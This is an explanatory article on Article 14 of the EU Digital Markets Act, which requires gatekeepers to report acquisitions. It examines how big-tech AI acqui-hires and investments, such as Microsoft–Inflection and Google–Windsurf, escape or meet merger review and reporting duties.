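# Article 14 of the EU Digital Markets Act as a check on big-tech AI deals

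## What must gatekeepers tell the Commission about their acquisitions?

Article 14 of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires a handful of very large platform companies to tell the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, about each merger or takeover they plan in the digital sector, however small the other company is. The rule matters for AI policy because companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon have been buying AI start-ups, hiring away their teams and investing in them, often through deals that ordinary merger law does not cover. Article 14 informs the Commission of some of these deals, but the power to examine or stop them has to come from other laws.

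The EU adopted the DMA to keep digital markets open to new competitors and fair to the businesses that depend on large platforms. Most of its obligations fall on gatekeepers, which are companies the Commission has designated because they run a platform service that many businesses and users depend on. The *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lists ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets two size tests. It must have had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer, in at least three member states, a core platform service that has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years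 running.

The European Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers in September 2023 and added Booking in May 2024, according to its annual report for 2024. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied the first formal review of the DMA, still put the number of gatekeepers at seven.

### The gap in merger control

Merger control is the older system. Under the EU Merger Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004), the Commission reviews large "concentrations" before they go ahead and can prohibit those that would significantly impede effective competition. A concentration is a lasting change of control that occurs when independent companies merge or one company acquires control of all or part of another. Control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence, whether through shares, assets, a contract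 or "any other means".

Companies must bring a concentration to the Commission only if it is big enough, and the regulation measures size by turnover, meaning sales in the previous financial year. On the main test, the companies involved must together have worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. A deal that fails this test can still qualify on a lower set of figures:

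- more than €2.5 billion of combined worldwide turnover;
- more than €100 million in the EU for each of at least two of the companies;
- in each of at least three member states, more than €100 million combined, and more than €25 million for each of at least two of the companies.

A deal meets neither test if every company involved makes more than two-thirds of its EU sales in the same member state.

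In a hypothetical deal, a gatekeeper with worldwide sales of €200 billion, including €50 billion in the EU, agrees to pay €2 billion for an AI start-up that sold €20 million worth of services last year, all in Europe. Their combined worldwide sales are forty times the main test's threshold. But that test also requires a second company with more than €250 million in EU sales, and the start-up has less than a tenth of that. The deal also fails the test with lower thresholds, because the start-up would need more than €25 million in sales in each of three countries. The Commission therefore has no automatic right to review the purchase, and would have none even at a price of €20 billion, because neither test considers price.

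Turnover is a poor measure of a company whose value lies in an unfinished model and a few dozen researchers, though it works reasonably well for a steelmaker or a supermarket chain. It is an even worse measure when the buyer takes only part of a company, because the regulation then counts only that part's turnover, and a research team may have none. National merger laws have their own thresholds, so a deal of this kind may still need clearance in a member state. Under the EU thresholds alone, the buyer in the example would not have to tell the Commission that the deal existed.

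### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 closes that information gap. Under its first paragraph, a gatekeeper must report any "intended concentration" in which the merging companies or the target provide core platform services, provide any other service in the digital sector, or "enable the collection of data". The digital sector covers all products and services supplied through online services, and the reference to data collection extends the duty further, for instance to the purchase of a fitness-tracker maker. There is no minimum turnover, price or market share. The duty applies whether or not the deal must also be notified under EU or national merger law, so a very large acquisition requires both filings, and the €2 billion purchase in the example must be reported.

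The one real limit on this duty is that it applies only to "concentrations", a term the DMA borrows from the Merger Regulation. If nobody acquires lasting control of a company or part of one, there is nothing to report. That leaves out many partnerships, meaning investments, cloud-supply contracts or licences under which an AI company stays formally independent. It is also unclear whether the duty covers acqui-hires, deals whose main purpose is to take over a company's staff, often together with a licence to its technology, because a team of engineers is not obviously "part" of a company in the way a factory or a subsidiary is. According to the European Commission, gatekeepers have reported several deals as a precaution, including some acqui-hires, while maintaining that they were not concentrations. The Commission sensibly encourages this whenever there is doubt, but a gatekeeper confident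 in its own reading of "control" can stay silent, and the Commission would then have to discover the deal by other means before it could disagree.

The gatekeeper must report a deal after the parties have signed the agreement, announced a public bid or acquired a controlling interest, and before they implement the deal. Article 14 does not set a number of days between the report and completion. If the parties sign and complete almost at once, which is easy when the main asset is a group of people changing employers, the Commission may get very little warning.

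The second paragraph sets out the minimum content. The gatekeeper must describe:

- the companies concerned, their annual turnover in the EU and worldwide, and their fields of activity;
- the value of the transaction, or an estimate of it;
- the nature of the deal and the reasons for it;
- the member states concerned;
- for any relevant core platform service, its annual EU turnover and its numbers of business users and end users.

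The transaction value is the most informative item here because the EU turnover thresholds ignore it. A price of a hundred times annual sales, as in the example, is a reasonable sign that the buyer sees something in the target that its accounts do not show. The minimum list does not include market shares, competitors or internal documents about the deal, so an official who reads a report learns that an acquisition is coming and roughly why, but has to look elsewhere for evidence of its likely effect on competition.

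Under Article 14(3), if an acquisition brings another core platform service above the DMA's user thresholds of 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users, the gatekeeper must tell the Commission within two months of completing the deal. The Commission can then consider whether the DMA's rules of conduct should cover that service too.

### Who sees the report

Article 14(4) requires the Commission to pass the information on to the competent authorities of the member states. It sets no deadline, whereas the Merger Regulation gives the Commission three working days to send national authorities a copy of a notification. Under Article 14(5), those authorities may use the information to request a referral under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation. Article 22 allows one or more member states to ask the Commission to examine a concentration that falls below the EU thresholds, if it affects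 trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition within their territory. They have 15 working days to ask, starting when they receive a notification of the deal or, if it needs none, when the deal is otherwise "made known" to them, so prompt forwarding could matter a good deal.

Under Article 36 of the DMA, the Commission may generally use information it collects under the DMA only for the purposes of the DMA. As an exception, authorities may also use Article 14 reports under the EU Merger Regulation and national merger rules. The exception does not mention the EU's rules on cartels and abuse of dominance.

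The public gets much less information than the Commission, and gets it later. The DMA requires the Commission to publish only an annual list of acquisitions, with due regard for business secrets. In practice, according to its *Questions and answers* on the DMA, the Commission also posts a non-confidential summary of each deal on a public register, naming the companies and describing their fields of activity and the nature and rationale of the transaction. It publishes these summaries on a rolling basis, but no earlier than four months after receiving the report. The first stage of an ordinary EU merger review, by comparison, normally takes at most 25 working days, or five weeks. A competitor or customer who first learns of an acquisition from the register may well find that the deal closed months ago.

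### The template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 14 July 2023, some weeks before it designated any gatekeepers. It was the Commission's second DMA template, after one for the annual reports in which gatekeepers explain how they comply with the rules of conduct. In *The European Commission's Template Relating to the Obligation to Inform*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary, Ribera Martínez (2023) noted that the acquisitions template is four pages long and stays close to the wording of Article 14. Gatekeepers email the completed template to a dedicated address, together with the non-confidential summary for the register.

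The Commission has deliberately kept the paperwork light. In its 2026 review, it said it had limited the template to strictly necessary information and avoided duplicating what merger law already requires. It found that gatekeepers had generally followed the template and saw no need to amend it. Four pages is a small burden for a company the size of Alphabet and leaves little excuse for not reporting a doubtful case. But because the filings contain so little, a national authority with concerns about a deal will usually need to ask the companies for more information.

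### The penalty for not reporting

Under Article 30 of the DMA, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently fails to provide the information Article 14 requires, or provides incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fine can be up to 1% of the company's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. For the gatekeeper in the example, with sales of €200 billion, the maximum fine would be €2 billion, the same as the price of the start-up.

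That is a large sum, though small compared with other penalties in this area of law. A gatekeeper that breaks the DMA's rules of conduct can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or up to 20% for a repeat offence. The Merger Regulation also sets a 10% ceiling for companies that complete a notifiable deal without notifying it, and a 1% ceiling for failings such as supplying misleading information. The DMA's legislators therefore penalised a missing report as a failure to provide information rather than as an unlawful merger. Article 14 also sets no consequence for the deal itself, which remains valid even if the gatekeeper never reported it.

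### What the duty is for

The EU's legislators explained Article 14's reporting duty in recital 71 of the DMA, one of the numbered explanatory passages that precede the binding articles. Their first reason was that the Commission needs to know what gatekeepers are buying so that it can review their status and adjust the list of services that the rules cover. The second was to monitor "broader contestability trends in the digital sector", contestability being roughly the ease with which newcomers can challenge established firms. National merger control and referrals to the Commission come after that. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, puts more emphasis on merger control. Its policy brief on digital mergers described the duty as part of a process to identify problematic acquisitions that would require a merger review.

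In 2026 the European Commission likewise described the objective as effective monitoring of gatekeepers' activities in digital markets and of the core platform services they provide. As an example of the duty's value, it said that the reports, 55 of them by the end of 2025, had confirmed the gatekeepers' growing interest in AI. Such information is useful for deciding whether the DMA should change, but collecting it is quite different from merger enforcement. Still, Bruegel's reading has support in the text. Although user numbers help the Commission keep its list of services current, a transaction value and a list of affected member states are most useful for deciding whether a deal deserves a closer look.

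### How a report differs from a merger notification

Commission staff have called Article 14 reports "notifications", which is confusing because in merger law a notification is a formal filing that starts a procedure. If the start-up in the example had EU sales of €300 million spread evenly across the member states, the deal would meet the main threshold. Under the Merger Regulation, the gatekeeper would then have to notify the Commission and wait for clearance before implementing the deal. The Commission would normally have 25 working days to approve the purchase or, if it had serious doubts, to open an in-depth investigation. The investigation could take another 90 working days, with extensions in some circumstances. The Commission could then clear the deal, clear it subject to conditions or prohibit it. If the companies had already implemented a deal that it prohibited, it could order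 them to undo it. If the Commission missed its deadlines, the deal would count as approved.

An Article 14 report does not start a review or impose a waiting period, and the gatekeeper needs no approval under Article 14 to proceed. If a start-up has sales of €20 million and the deal requires no national merger filing, the gatekeeper could sign on Monday, report the deal on Tuesday and own the start-up on Wednesday without breaching Article 14. The DMA allows the Commission to ban acquisitions only for a limited period, as a remedy against a gatekeeper that has systematically broken the rules of conduct. The Commission can make that finding only after issuing at least three non-compliance decisions against the company within eight years, and failures to report under Article 14 do not count towards the three.

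## What did the duty achieve in the Microsoft–Inflection deal?

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the team at Inflection, a Californian AI start-up. Its Article 14 report on the deal achieved very little, because Microsoft sent it almost seven months later, after the staff had moved and an attempt to bring the deal before the Commission had failed. The case still matters for Article 14 because three competition authorities considered whether hiring a company's team (an "acqui-hire") can be a merger, and gatekeepers have to report such a deal only if it is one.

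### The deal

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. The company built its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and other AI products, and in May 2023 released Pi, a free chatbot designed as a sympathetic companion. Microsoft had invested in Inflection and given it a line of credit before announcing, on 19 March 2024, that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan to lead a new consumer AI unit. Most of Inflection's team of 70 joined them, Foo reported for Reuters in *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says*.

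The job offers were part of a larger package. The fullest public account of it is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the decision in which the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the deal. Besides hiring the staff, Microsoft:

- paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property;
- paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring;
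- increased Inflection's line of credit and loosened the conditions on it;
- agreed that some of the former employees would give Inflection technical support for a transition period.

The published decision omits the prices, but Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay Inflection $650 million (Hemmadi, 2024, *Big Tech's AI 'acqui-hire' deals aren't a worrying trend*). Inflection remained an independent company, kept ownership of Pi and its models, and turned to selling AI to businesses. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in buying the whole company because it already had Copilot and did not need a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark.

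### How the EU lost its chance to review the deal

The Commission did not need an Article 14 report to find out about the deal. Margrethe Vestager, then its competition chief, commented on it around the time it was announced. The deal fell below the EU turnover thresholds and the companies did not notify it in any member state, so the Commission could review it only if member states referred it under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. According to the European Commission (2024), it requested information from both companies, concluded in July that the deal met the conditions for a referral, and invited the member states to make one, which seven did.

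One of the seven requests came from the Dutch competition authority, ACM. It explained in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that it was concerned Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant, leaving people with fewer chatbots to choose from and weakening innovation. ACM's chairman, Martijn Snoep, said that whether this harm would follow "remains to be seen", which was why ACM had wanted an investigation.

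The requests relied on a 2021 policy under which the Commission was willing to accept referrals even from countries whose own merger laws did not cover the deal. The aim was to catch "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a small one to remove a future competitor. None of the seven countries had the power to review the Inflection deal, according to *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval?*, an account of the case by the law firm Bird & Bird.

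The policy was already under challenge in court. Illumina, an American genetic-analysis company, had agreed in 2020 to buy Grail, which was developing blood tests to detect cancer early. Grail had no turnover, so the deal met neither the EU thresholds nor any national ones. At the Commission's invitation, France asked for a review, and five other countries joined the request. The Commission prohibited the deal, ordered Illumina to undo it and fined the company €432 million for completing it without clearance.

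On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that the Commission should never have taken the case. The Commission may not encourage or accept referrals from national authorities that cannot review the deal under their own law, according to the court's summary, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024). A lower court had treated Article 22 as a "corrective mechanism" for harmful deals that the thresholds miss. The higher court rejected that reading because companies must be able to work out easily whether a deal needs a review, and by which authority. The Commission withdrew the prohibition, the order and the fine three days later, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

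The judgment came 16 days before the Commission's deadline for deciding on the Inflection requests. All seven countries withdrew their requests, and on 18 September the Commission announced that it would take no decision. But it said in the same statement that the deal was a concentration.

### When does hiring a team amount to a merger?

The European Commission reasoned that Microsoft had acquired everything needed to take over Inflection's position in the markets for foundation models and chatbots. It also noted that Inflection had announced a shift to a different business, so the agreements had brought about a structural change in the market. On this reasoning, Microsoft could take over Inflection's position with a non-exclusive licence and the people who knew how to develop the technology, without owning Inflection's shares or code. If Inflection had hired a new team and gone on developing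 consumer chatbots, the Commission would have found it harder to argue that its market position had moved to Microsoft.

That explanation takes up one paragraph of a press statement, and without a formal decision Microsoft had nothing to challenge in court. The CMA explained its reasoning at much greater length, though under a different law. The UK test is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, where an enterprise is all or part of a business's activities. The UK Supreme Court has distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", such as equipment and workers that the buyer could have acquired separately on the open market. An enterprise is a combination of assets that allows an existing business activity to continue.

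Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. It said that each person it hired from Inflection had chosen to resign and accept an individual offer, that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and that other Inflection employees had stayed or gone elsewhere. Microsoft said it had taken the licence so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Those staff now worked on Copilot, while Inflection still ran Pi and could license its technology to anyone.

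The CMA looked at the deal's economic effect. Nearly all of Inflection's team had moved to Microsoft, under arrangements that let them keep using their know-how. Models and chatbots quickly become obsolete unless skilled people keep developing them, so the CMA regarded the team as the core of the business. By hiring its members together, Microsoft gained a group with established projects, priorities and ways of working that could start on Copilot immediately. The CMA considered that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence.

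The waiver is the hardest part of the deal to reconcile with Microsoft's account. A company that recruits on the open market does not normally pay the previous employer and its shareholders to give up legal claims, and the CMA found that Microsoft's job offers were conditional on this agreement. The $650 million price is also hard to explain as a recruitment cost, since it comes to more than $9 million for each member of a team of 70.

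Microsoft did not change its position after the Commission's statement. According to Foo, a spokesperson told Reuters that recruiting skilled people is good for competition and that authorities should not regard it as a merger. The claim about competition has some merit, because competition between employers raises engineers' pay, and a team that is short of money may achieve more at a richer company. But these are reasons for an authority to clear a deal after reviewing it, and they do not determine whether the deal is a merger that it can review.

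The effect on employees may not be good in the long run either. Becker, Bien and Doganoglu (2025), in *Microsoft/Inflection*, pointed out that an acqui-hire can remove a competing employer from the labour market, which leaves the buyer with less reason to offer good conditions later. They argued that hiring a group of employees can be a merger when the group has a distinct market position that moves with it. Their German example was the ticketing company CTS Eventim, which recruited agents from its rival Four Artists and gained the artists they represented as customers. They acknowledged that German legal scholars dispute this view of group hiring.

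By that standard, hiring three researchers from a laboratory of a thousand would rarely be a merger, while hiring nearly everyone at Inflection probably would be. Many deals will fall in between. In its annual report on the DMA for 2024, the European Commission accepted that whether an acqui-hire counts as a merger is "not always clear" and may require thorough case-by-case analysis. According to PYMNTS, Olivier Guersent, then the Commission's most senior competition official, favoured a broad approach in which authorities would treat a company's workforce as an asset and not merely as a series of individual hires.

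Whether an acqui-hire is a concentration affects more than the duty to report it. If the deal is a concentration and is large enough to require a merger notification, the buyer may have to wait for clearance before the new staff can start work, as the law firm Morais Leitão warned.

### The British and German reviews

The CMA and Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, agreed with the Commission that the deal was a merger, but only the CMA could examine whether it would harm competition.

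The CMA's unit for finding mergers that companies have not notified picked out the Inflection deal. By 22 March, three days after the announcement, the CMA was asking Microsoft for information. Inflection's UK turnover was too small to give the CMA jurisdiction, but UK law also lets it review a merger if the businesses together supply at least 25% of some type of product or service and the merger adds to that share. The CMA counted UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and found a combined share of 60–70%, of which Inflection's Pi contributed at most five percentage points. The total included ChatGPT because the CMA considered that Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI had given it material influence over that company. This share test is very flexible, and the Commission has no equivalent.

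On 4 September, the day after the Illumina judgment, the CMA cleared the deal. Pi had a very small market share and had struggled to keep its users. Its emotional intelligence set it apart from other chatbots, but rivals did not see this as much of a threat and could have copied it if customers came to value it. Inflection's plans to sell its models to businesses were at an early stage, and none of the potential customers had found a feature that made the models more attractive than established suppliers' products. The CMA therefore saw no realistic prospect that the loss of Inflection would substantially reduce competition.

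The CMA's view of Inflection was much less flattering than that of ACM, which had described a successful chatbot with a fast-growing user base. The CMA's view deserves more weight because the CMA had read both companies' internal documents and questioned their competitors, whereas ACM was explaining why it had wanted an investigation.

The Bundeskartellamt took up the case after the Commission had dropped it. It examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders, and concluded that Microsoft had in effect taken over the company. The deal's price exceeded Germany's €400 million threshold, but the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few users there. The Bundeskartellamt therefore closed the case in November 2024 without assessing the effect on competition, according to its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger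 control in Germany* (2024). Its president, Andreas Mundt, still took the case as evidence that German law can reach acqui-hires.

Becker and colleagues supported a proposal to let the German authority consider highly probable growth in domestic users. That would make sense for start-ups, because buyers often pay for users the company does not have yet. The US Federal Trade Commission began its own review in June 2024, and it was still pending in March 2025.

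An EU review might well have ended in clearance too. Vestager told Hemmadi that the Commission would not necessarily have objected to an ordinary purchase of a small company. She said that companies that structure their deals differently to avoid scrutiny perhaps "take a lot of trouble for no obvious reason". If the Commission had found a problem, it would also have struggled to find a good remedy, because prohibiting an acqui-hire means stopping people from taking jobs they want. Becker and colleagues suggested requiring Microsoft to assign some of the former Inflection staff to a competitor, for a fee, until that company had become a viable rival, perhaps after three years. This would work only if the engineers were willing to go.

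### A report seven months late

Microsoft finally reported the deal under Article 14 on 17 October 2024, according to the European Commission. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, gives the same date in its *Big Tech M&A Tracker*, which it compiles partly from the public register. In its report, Microsoft still denied that the deal was a concentration. No EU review followed. An Article 14 report cannot restart a review, although Bird & Bird said this one had.

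If the Commission was right that the deal was a concentration, Microsoft should have reported it before carrying it out. It would have had little time, because at least one of the agreements dates from 18 March 2024 and the CMA treated the deal as completed on 19 March. Even if Microsoft had reported on time, the Commission might have learned of the deal only a day before the public announcement. Microsoft reported it four weeks after the Commission had publicly called it a concentration. The timing suggests that the Commission's investigation led to the report, although Article 14 is supposed to work the other way round.

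With an earlier report, the Commission would have learned the price and Microsoft's stated reasons in March, and might have invited referrals well before July. But the main obstacle would have remained, because the seven countries had no jurisdiction to review the deal under their own laws. Even if the Commission had opened a review in the spring, Microsoft could have challenged it on the same ground as Illumina, which won its case after the Commission had already prohibited its deal.

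The late report does not seem to have helped the Bundeskartellamt much either. The Commission may have forwarded it during the German inquiry, but the Bundeskartellamt did not mention it when announcing the outcome, and linked its own involvement to the Commission's statement of 18 September.

Microsoft's delay could in principle have led to a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, or about $2.1 billion on 2023 figures, more than three times the reported price of the deal. In its annual report, the European Commission cited the filing as an example of a reported acqui-hire and did not criticise its timing. The Commission might have struggled to show that Microsoft had been negligent in March 2024, when the legal status of such deals was much less settled. A gatekeeper that hired almost all of a start-up's staff on similar terms today without reporting it would have a weaker excuse.

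## Which AI deals are reported, and which are not?

Gatekeepers sent the European Commission 3 reports in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 36 in 2025, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The 2023 figure covers less than four months, because the Commission designated the first gatekeepers that September. The increase from 16 to 36 is more informative because it compares two full years.

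Many of the 2025 reports concerned AI. The European Commission noted a "prevalence" of AI transactions in its annual report, and in its review of the DMA, published a few weeks earlier, it called AI the focus of the "vast majority" of that year's acquisitions. It gave no number in either document and did not define an AI deal, so the exact count is unclear. Its total for 2026 should appear in the next annual report, in 2027.

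### The deals on the register

SOMO's researchers counted big-tech acquisitions using the public register, commercial databases and news reports. In *Big Tech’s AI Shopping Spree*, Çavuş found that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft made at least 25 acquisitions in 2025, up from 19 in 2024 and 13 in 2023. Fifteen of the 25 targets (60%) worked in AI-related markets, which Çavuş defined broadly to include chips, data centres and cloud infrastructure. "Most" is therefore a safer description of AI's share than "the vast majority".

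Nineteen of the 25 acquisitions came from the register. SOMO marks some of them with an asterisk to show that the buyer disputes that the EU Merger Regulation applies.

| Buyer | Reported, no asterisk | Reported, with asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | AdHawk | Atlantic Quantum, deepsense.ai, HTC, Logic and Rhythm, Upollo, Windsurf |
| Amazon | Bee, Viziotix | none |
| Apple | IC Mask Design, Pointable, RAC7, Styra, TrueMeeting, WhyLabs | none |
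| Meta | PlayAI, WaveForms AI | none |
| Microsoft | Mahi Labs | Tumult Labs |

Few of these companies are well known. One of them, Bee, makes a bracelet that records and transcribes the conversations around its wearer. According to Çavuş, Amazon may build Bee's features into its Alexa voice assistant. Amazon's deal with Bee fits well with the DMA's reference to targets that "enable the collection of data".

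SOMO's 19 deals are just over half of the Commission's 36 reports, partly because SOMO tracks only five of the seven gatekeepers, leaving out Booking and ByteDance. It also leaves out joint ventures, which gatekeepers sometimes report. Osborne Clarke's *DMA notifications reveal six themes in European TMT business transactions* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the 55 reports, mentions joint ventures in factory automation and in AI for businesses.

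The rest of the difference arises because the Commission waits at least four months before publishing a summary. SOMO last updated its tracker on 4 February 2026, so it could not have included anything reported after early October 2025. The latest deal it took from the register is Google's acquisition of Upollo, dated 10 September. Amazon's deal with Pixwise, which the Commission cites in its annual report as an example of a reported acqui-hire, is missing from the tracker.

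Because of the same delay, a deal missing from the register is not necessarily a breach of Article 14. SOMO found six of the 25 acquisitions through other sources, and the buyers announced three of these in December 2025. One was Meta's purchase of Butterfly Effect, the company behind the AI agent Manus, for a reported price of more than $2 billion. Meta could have reported the deal the day it was announced, and the public might still not have known by February. Google agreed to buy the cloud-security company Wiz in March 2025, but a gatekeeper may report a deal at any time before completing it. Google was still waiting for the Commission's approval when Çavuş wrote.

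Despite its delays, the register is the best public source on these companies' smaller purchases. SOMO found acquisitions there that no other database listed. Microsoft was the only one of the five companies that systematically disclosed its acquisitions to investors, but it stopped after the DMA came into force. SOMO has stopped updating its own tracker and directs readers to the register.

Of the 25 acquisitions in 2025, only the $32 billion purchase of Wiz went to the Commission for merger approval. Çavuş found this "very troubling" and suggested that big technology companies were structuring deals to avoid merger control. That may be true of some deals, but it cannot explain most of the other 24. When Apple buys a small software company outright, the deal escapes EU review because the target's turnover is too low. An acqui-hire of the same company would escape review for the same reason,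 regardless of its structure.

### Google and Windsurf

The largest disputed deal on the register is between Google and Windsurf, a start-up that makes AI coding tools. In April 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was in talks to buy the whole company for $3 billion. The talks failed, reportedly because OpenAI would have had to share Windsurf's technology with Microsoft under their partnership agreement, and Microsoft would not make an exception.

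In July Google hired Windsurf's top executives and other key staff and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. It reportedly paid $2.4 billion. Cognition, another AI coding company, then bought what was left of Windsurf for an estimated $250 million.

Çavuş asked why Google would pay $2.4 billion for only a subset of Windsurf's assets if a buyer could get control of key parts of the company for $250 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because Cognition's $250 million bid was for a company that had just lost its leaders. But it suggests that most of Windsurf's value lay in the people who left, and Google paid far too much for the sum to be plausible as a recruitment fee.

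It is less clear that the deal was a concentration. The Commission said that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team was one on the grounds that Inflection's market position had moved to Microsoft. Google took only part of Windsurf's team, and Cognition acquired the remaining business. If Windsurf's position in the market for coding tools moved at all, it is at least as plausible that it moved to Cognition as to Google. Google therefore has a better argument than Microsoft had that its deal was not a concentration, though the Commission might answer that a coding tool without its leading engineers will not keep its position for long.

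Google reported the Windsurf deal anyway, apparently in the same month that it hired the staff. SOMO's tracker dates the deal to 11 July 2025, which would be the date of Google's report if SOMO followed the same practice as for Inflection. For that deal, the tracker uses the date of Microsoft's report, almost seven months after the hiring.

A full takeover of Windsurf would probably have escaped EU merger review as well. Its remaining business sold for about $250 million, so it is unlikely to have had EU sales of €250 million a year, or even the €100 million that the lower test requires. The deal's structure may have mattered more under national merger laws, some of which take a deal's price into account, and for authorities outside Europe.

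### Why report a deal and deny that it is a concentration?

Article 14 covers only concentrations, so a gatekeeper that believes it has not made one has nothing to report. According to Çavuş, Google nevertheless argued in six of its seven reports in 2025 that the Commission had no jurisdiction under the EU Merger Regulation. Google probably meant that the deals were not concentrations, rather than that they were too small, because SOMO puts asterisks on three deals that the Commission cites as acqui-hires (HTC, Logic and Rhythm, and Upollo) and none on many ordinary purchases of small companies.

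Reporting such a deal "on a cautionary basis", as the Commission calls it, takes little effort, does not delay the deal, and protects against a fine for failing to report. If Google did not report the deal and the Commission later decided that it was a concentration, the maximum fine, based on Alphabet's 2024 turnover, would be about $3.5 billion, more than the reported price of the Windsurf deal.

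The denial also protects the gatekeeper in later deals. Article 14 uses merger law's definition of a concentration, so a company that accepted that a small acqui-hire was a concentration would struggle to deny it for a similar deal above the turnover thresholds. The classification matters much more there because the buyer would have to wait for clearance. By reporting the smaller deal as a precaution, the gatekeeper can satisfy the Commission and keep its legal argument for the larger one.

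Osborne Clarke attributed some cautionary reports to uncertainty about the scope of the duty rather than tactics. This uncertainty also affects joint ventures. Under the Merger Regulation, creating a joint venture is a concentration only if the new company is "full-function", meaning that it will operate as an independent business on a lasting basis. A joint venture that mainly does research for its parents would not normally qualify, but the parents may not know at the outset how independent it will become. Osborne Clarke also found that several reported acqui-hires, in fields including 5G, smartphones and virtual reality, came with non-exclusive licences, as in the Windsurf deal.

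Gatekeepers may have become more cautious after the Inflection case. Nine deals in SOMO's tracker carry an asterisk: the seven from 2025, Inflection, and Microsoft's deal with Bluesky Data in November 2024. All nine date from after 18 September 2024, when the Commission declared the Inflection deal a concentration. Greater caution could help explain why the number of reports more than doubled in 2025 while SOMO's count of acquisitions rose by only about a third. But an increase in acqui-hires would produce the same pattern, and nine deals are too few to separate the two explanations.

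Alphabet or Microsoft was the buyer in all nine deals. Apple and Meta have no disputed deals on the list, which might mean that they made no acqui-hires, that they reported some without objecting, or that they were confident enough in their legal position to report nothing. The register does not show which, because it contains only what gatekeepers choose to send.

### Partnerships and minority stakes

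Some of the largest recent AI deals are investments that leave the AI company formally independent. Whatever their size, they count as concentrations only if the investor gains control. A gatekeeper that invests billions in a leading AI developer without gaining control therefore does not have to report the deal, although it would have to report buying a five-person start-up.

Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI and holds roughly 27% of its for-profit arm, according to Çavuş. In June 2024, Margrethe Vestager announced that the Commission had examined the relationship and concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. On that view, there was no concentration for Microsoft to report under Article 14. Microsoft had in any case begun investing in 2019, four years before it became a gatekeeper.

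An investor can have a great deal of influence over a company without legally controlling it. If press reports are right, the terms of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI were enough to stop OpenAI from buying Windsurf for $3 billion. The CMA's view that Microsoft has material influence over OpenAI rests on a UK standard that is lower than the EU's test for control. Article 14 uses the EU test, so the Commission is not automatically told about relationships that meet only the UK standard.

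Google has invested $3 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for a stake that Çavuş put at a reported 14%. A stake of that size would not normally give Google control unless it came with special rights, such as a veto over Anthropic's budget or business plan.

Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, is a closer case. A 49% stake gives a shareholder little power if a single owner holds the other 51% and the contracts grant no vetoes, but it could decide every shareholder meeting if hundreds of small investors hold the rest and many never vote. Whether the deal must be reported therefore depends on voting rights and contracts that are mostly confidential, and Meta has to make the first assessment itself.

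There is no sign that gatekeepers reported any of these three investments. SOMO's tracker has no entry for OpenAI, Anthropic or Scale AI. SOMO leaves out investments that do not give control, but it says it includes every acquisition on the register except joint ventures, so a reported stake should appear. The missing Scale AI entry is the strongest evidence, because Meta made that investment in June 2025, early enough for the Commission to have published a summary before SOMO's last update. Still, SOMO's list is privately compiled, and a missing entry does not prove that Meta failed to report the investment.

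EU competition law can still apply to minority stakes. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Enforcement in 2025*, a law firm's review of the year, describes a case about Delivery Hero's 15% non-controlling stake in Glovo, another food-delivery company. The Commission found that the stake had enabled the two companies to exchange sensitive information, divide up markets and agree not to hire each other's staff. But the Commission acted under the rules against anticompetitive agreements, and it needed evidence of what the companies had done. It would not have learned of the stake through Article 14.

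### Buyers that are not gatekeepers

Whether Article 14 applies to a deal also depends on the buyer. AI start-ups are well within its scope as targets because they provide services in the digital sector, but only gatekeepers have to report buying them. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the seven gatekeepers at the end of 2025.

Of the three companies that tried to acquire Windsurf or part of it, only Google was a gatekeeper, so only Google could have had to report its deal to the Commission under Article 14. Its deal was also the one whose status as a concentration was most doubtful. OpenAI would not have had to report its $3 billion purchase of the whole company if the deal had gone through, and Cognition did not have to report its purchase of the remaining business.

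Nvidia is unlikely to become a gatekeeper through its main business, because the DMA's list of core platform services does not include chips. Article 14 did not require Nvidia to report its December 2025 deal with the chip designer Groq, which closely resembled Google's deal with Windsurf. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired Groq's chief executive and other staff. The reported price was $20 billion, about eight times what Google paid.

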